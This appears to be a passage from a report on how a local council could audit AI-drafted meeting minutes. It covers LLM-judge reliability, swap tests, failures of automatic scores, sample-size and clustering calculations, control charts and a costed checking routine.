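The method worked well in a controlled test. The researchers made small edits to scientific sentences to make them sound less or more certain. Their judge recognized 99 of 100 weakened sentences and 91 of 100 strengthened ones. It was less reliable on the 100 pairs meant to be equally certain. It wrongly found an increase in certainty in nine pairs and a decrease in four, and it gave contradictory answers on another 25 when the order of the sentences changed.

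Those false alarms could mislead an audit. Suppose a tool changes the certainty of 100 claims out of 1,000, half in each direction. At the rates in that test, the judge would find about 46 of the 50 real increases and nearly all of the decreases. It would also report 81 false increases and 36 false decreases among the other 900 claims. In total, it would report about 127 increases and 86 decreases, a 60:40 split, even though the tool favored neither direction. The difference between nine false increases and four false decreases in the test is too small to prove that the judge leans toward increases, but an auditor should run it on a few hundred unchanged claims before trusting its totals.

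Replacing the judge with one careful person wouldn't solve this, since people in the same research agreed only weakly about certainty. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was about 0.25, compared with about 0.8 for the students who marked errors in meeting summaries for Kirstein and colleagues. People seem to find it much easier to agree that a decision is missing than that one sentence sounds firmer than another. Three of the certainty researchers agreed well on sentences that someone had deliberately strengthened or weakened, but poorly on those meant to be unchanged. An auditor can therefore give some weight to clear differences, but should average several readers' ratings before drawing any conclusion from slight ones.

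### Swap tests and separate questions

A council can run Rickman's swap test on its own tool, using perhaps 50 case notes and counting which claims survive in the men's and women's versions. It should also summarize the unchanged notes twice, since many tools produce a different summary each time. Differences between the men's and women's summaries are meaningful only if they are more consistent than the differences between two summaries of the same note. A swap test can't reveal a fault that affects everyone equally, so a tool that dropped every objection would pass.

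Another method checks whether readers of the record would learn the right facts. Someone writes questions from the source, such as "What has to happen before the shelter moves?" One person answers from the recording and another from the record, without seeing each other's answers. The person using the recording answers that the building has to pass its fire inspection, while the person using the AI draft answers that nothing has to happen. Someone must also write questions from the record, such as "How will late workers get to the shelter?", to catch details the AI made up.

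Software can answer the questions, but a mismatch may then come from a software error. The AutoMin competition included questions about meeting transcripts, such as which of several plans a team had chosen. The best system, GPT-4o, averaged 7.74 out of 10. Newer models would probably do better, but someone should still check the answers from the source.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses |
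|---|---|---|
| Text diff | Every change of wording between two drafts | Which changes matter, and anything lost between a transcript and a summary |
| Claim-level audit | Omissions, additions, wrong facts and wrong speakers | Slight shifts in tone or certainty |
| Paired comparison | Changes in certainty or, with a different question, in tone | Claims that disappeared |
| Swap test | Unequal treatment of different people | Faults that affect everyone |
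| Separate questions | Omissions and changed facts that would mislead a reader | Whatever nobody thought to ask |

### Where automatic scores fail

All of this takes time, so a council may prefer software that gives each record a score. The oldest scores count the words that a summary shares with a reference written by a person. They are hard to use in an office, where the only reference is often a set of minutes that the clerk made by editing the AI draft. The draft and the edited minutes will share most of their words, whatever the draft left out.

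Kirstein and colleagues compared such scores with the errors people had marked. In about a third of the pairings between a score and a type of error, the score did not respond to the error or even improved with it. ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, tended to fall when a summary lacked information, but it hardly reflected how serious the omission was. BLEU, which also counts shared phrases, rose as inventions became more serious, and so did QuestEval, an automatic version of the question method. These results come from 35 summaries by one older model, so the exact figures may not apply to current tools, but the weakness probably does, because an invented sentence can still use the expected words.

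Counting shared words can work better than newer methods of comparing a summary with its source. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, studied one-line hotel descriptions that a model had written from longer texts. The share of a description's words that also appeared in the source correlated at 0.63 with people's judgments of whether the line contained an error, higher than most of the more complex scores. This measure works for short claims that should stay close to their source, but it can't detect omissions, and a missing "not" barely changes the score.

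The AutoMin competition tested an LLM judge by accident. The organizers discovered that 45 sets of AI-written minutes from the European Parliament had been attached to the wrong meetings. Their GPT-4 judge gave these minutes an average of 1.20 out of 5 for covering the main topics, compared with 4.61 for minutes attached to the right meeting. The grammar scores were similar (4.82 and 4.98, a difference that could be due to chance), as they should be, because the mismatched minutes were still well written. A council that averaged all the scores together would therefore hide part of the failure.

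Recognizing minutes of a different meeting is easy, however. On ordinary minutes of project meetings, the same judge's scores correlated with human scores at only 0.17 for coverage and 0.13 for relevance. ROUGE-1 did better, at about 0.3. Asking the judge to reason step by step brought its scores no closer to people's, though Shinde and colleagues had hoped it would. A judge that catches gross mismatches can therefore still be poor at ranking two plausible sets of minutes.

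Laban and colleagues found a similar limit when they checked whether general-purpose scores could replace the specialized scoring software in DELEGATE-52, their test of repeated editing. Across 9,851 restored documents, the best substitute was GPT-5.4 acting as a judge, whose scores had a correlation of 0.63 with the software's. The correlation fell to 0.47 when the restored document was within 20 percent of the original's length, so that missing text didn't reveal the damage. Embeddings and LLM judges tended to overrate damaged documents because they still looked much like the originals, while scores based on wording tended to penalize harmless rephrasing. The comparison treats the specialized software's scores as correct, though they are imperfect too.

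Judges also differ in strictness. In the hotel study, two groups of people each marked about 320 errors, GPT-4o marked 556, and OpenAI's o3-mini marked very few. The models marked more errors when the researchers asked them to be more lenient.

LLM judges also tend to prefer AI-written summaries to human ones. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had nine small models compare human and AI summaries of about the same length. The models saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a choice only if it stayed the same. The models rarely chose the human summary, and nearly all of them preferred the AI version more strongly when its wording differed more from the human one. When the two were similar, the order of the summaries had more influence. No people ranked these pairs, so some of the AI summaries may have been better. Even so, a council shouldn't ask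 a model whether the clerk's minutes or the AI draft is better.

Checking for one type of error at a time seems to help. Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp (2024), in *Is my Meeting Summary Good?*, built an AI judge that does this by listing possible examples of an error, rating how serious each one is and then giving a score. With GPT-4o, separating these steps raised accuracy at detecting inventions from 71 to 78 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. The full system's scores matched human ratings more closely than those of earlier methods, but it still had difficulty with omissions and inventions, the errors that matter most in a record. Its scores also tended to be too harsh until the researchers gave it feedback based on human ratings.

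Paying strangers to check isn't a safe alternative. Schmidtová and colleagues recruited 124 people online and tested their attention with obvious errors, such as a promise of views over the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. Only 24 percent passed the test. When experts reviewed 60 of the errors these people had marked, slightly over half weren't errors. Councils also couldn't send confidential recordings to strangers, so their own staff will have to do the checking.

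### How many claims to check

An audit of a whole archive has to rely on a sample. Suppose Eastmere wants to know whether its tool makes claims firmer more often than it makes them more tentative. If there is no bias, about half of the changes should go each way. The number of changed claims needed to tell a true share *p* from one half is

*n* = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)))² / (*p* − 0.5)²

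The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real bias. For a 60:40 split, *p* is 0.6 and *n* is about 194. Only claims whose certainty changed count toward *n*, so if 30 percent of claims change, the auditor has to check about 650, or 22 meetings at 30 claims per meeting.

If only 3 percent of claims change, the number needed rises to about 6,500, which would take more meetings than Eastmere holds in a year. But a bias would then do less harm, because with a 60:40 split, claims made firmer would outnumber those made more tentative by only 6 in every 1,000 claims.

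The figure of 22 meetings is too low even at the higher rate, because claims from the same meeting aren't independent. They share a microphone, a template, a chair and often a clerk. One rambling meeting in which everybody hedged could supply a dozen changes in the same direction. Statisticians call this clustering and adjust for it by multiplying the sample size by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of changed claims per meeting and *ρ* says how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If 9 of the 30 claims change and *ρ* is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.8. Eastmere would then need about 350 changed claims, or 39 meetings. The 0.1 is a guess, but the council could estimate the real value from its first 20 audits.

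At 20 meetings a year, Eastmere would need about two years to reach 39. Councils that use the same tool could reach that number sooner by pooling their results. If 12 councils each audited four meetings with the same rules, they would have 48 within a year.

A sample can estimate a common bias but will often miss rare, serious errors, which caused most of the damage in DELEGATE-52. Suppose two of Eastmere's 200 sets of minutes each year omit the condition on a major decision. A random sample of 20 would have a 19 percent chance of including at least one of them. This is the main reason to check every formal decision and sample the rest.

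### Monitoring over time

Factories use control charts to notice when a process has changed, and a council could use one for its records. It would plot the share of claims missing from the minutes each quarter, with a line at the long-run average *p̄* and limits at

*p̄* ± 3√(*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) / *n*)

If 10 percent of claims are usually missing and the council checks 150 per quarter, the chart's limits are about 3 and 17 percent. A quarter outside them deserves an investigation. If the 150 claims come from five meetings of 30 claims each and *ρ* is 0.1, clustering raises the upper limit to about 25 percent, so the chart would quickly reveal only a large change.

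A control chart also cannot reveal a constant bias in an AI drafting tool, because it compares the tool only with its own past. If the tool has dropped half of all objections since the council bought it, that rate becomes the average line and the chart shows nothing unusual. Finding this kind of bias requires comparing the records with their sources.

A sudden change is most likely when the model is updated. Eastmere could keep 20 transcripts, subject to its privacy rules, along with their claim lists and the old model's summaries. When the vendor announces a new version, the council would use it to summarize the same transcripts and compare only the claims that one model kept and the other dropped. Suppose the new model drops 30 claims that the old one kept, and keeps 15 that the old one dropped. If the claims were independent, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 4 percent of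 the time. Using the same transcripts removes the differences between meetings, which would otherwise require a much larger sample. Each model should summarize every transcript several times, so that the result doesn't depend on one unusual draft.

The judge also has to stay the same. The AutoMin organizers had GPT-4 score the same minutes with the same prompt in 2023 and again in 2025, so only the version of the judge had changed. One team's average coverage score fell from 3.83 to 2.57 out of 5, while the average for minutes that GPT-4 itself had written in 2023 fell only from 4.50 to 4.30. A council that scored each year's records with the latest model could conclude that its minutes were getting worse when they weren't. To avoid this, it can keep using one version or have the new judge rescore a set of old records.

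### A routine for one council

The table shows how many hours a proportionate routine might take at Eastmere, assuming 200 meetings a year with four formal decisions each. The hours are assumed rather than measured.

| Step | Hours a year | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Check all 800 formal decisions against the recording, at three minutes each | 40 | Untested proposal |
| Audit every claim in 20 randomly chosen meetings, at three hours each | 60 | Researchers use similar checks to study summaries; untested as an office routine |
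| Have a second person audit five of those meetings | 15 | Common in research, with good agreement on types of error |
| Review a paired certainty comparison of the sampled claims | 5 | Tested on scientific and medical sentences, not minutes |
| Run a swap test on 50 case notes | 10 | Tested on care records from one London council |
| Compare the old and new models after one update | 20 | Untested proposal |

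The total is 150 hours, or 45 minutes per meeting, which would cost £4,500 at £30 an hour. The software would add about $5, because comparing 600 claims in both orders takes 1,200 judgments, and Laban and colleagues put the price of GPT-5.4's judgments at about $4 per 1,000.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much time the tool saves. If it saves 90 minutes per meeting, the routine takes half of that time. A council that can manage only one step should choose the check on formal decisions, which takes 12 minutes per meeting. Before opening the minutes, someone other than the clerk who edited them would listen to the moment of decision and answer four fixed questions: what did the committee decide, on what condition, by when, and who objected? Three minutes per check may be too short if the condition came up earlier in the discussion, so the council should time the first few dozen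 checks before it sets a budget.

The random sample should come next. Without it, the council would learn nothing about what happens to reasons, objections and hedges outside formal decisions, and it couldn't tell an isolated error from a bias. A smaller council could start with ten meetings and publish the labels so that others using the same tool could add theirs.
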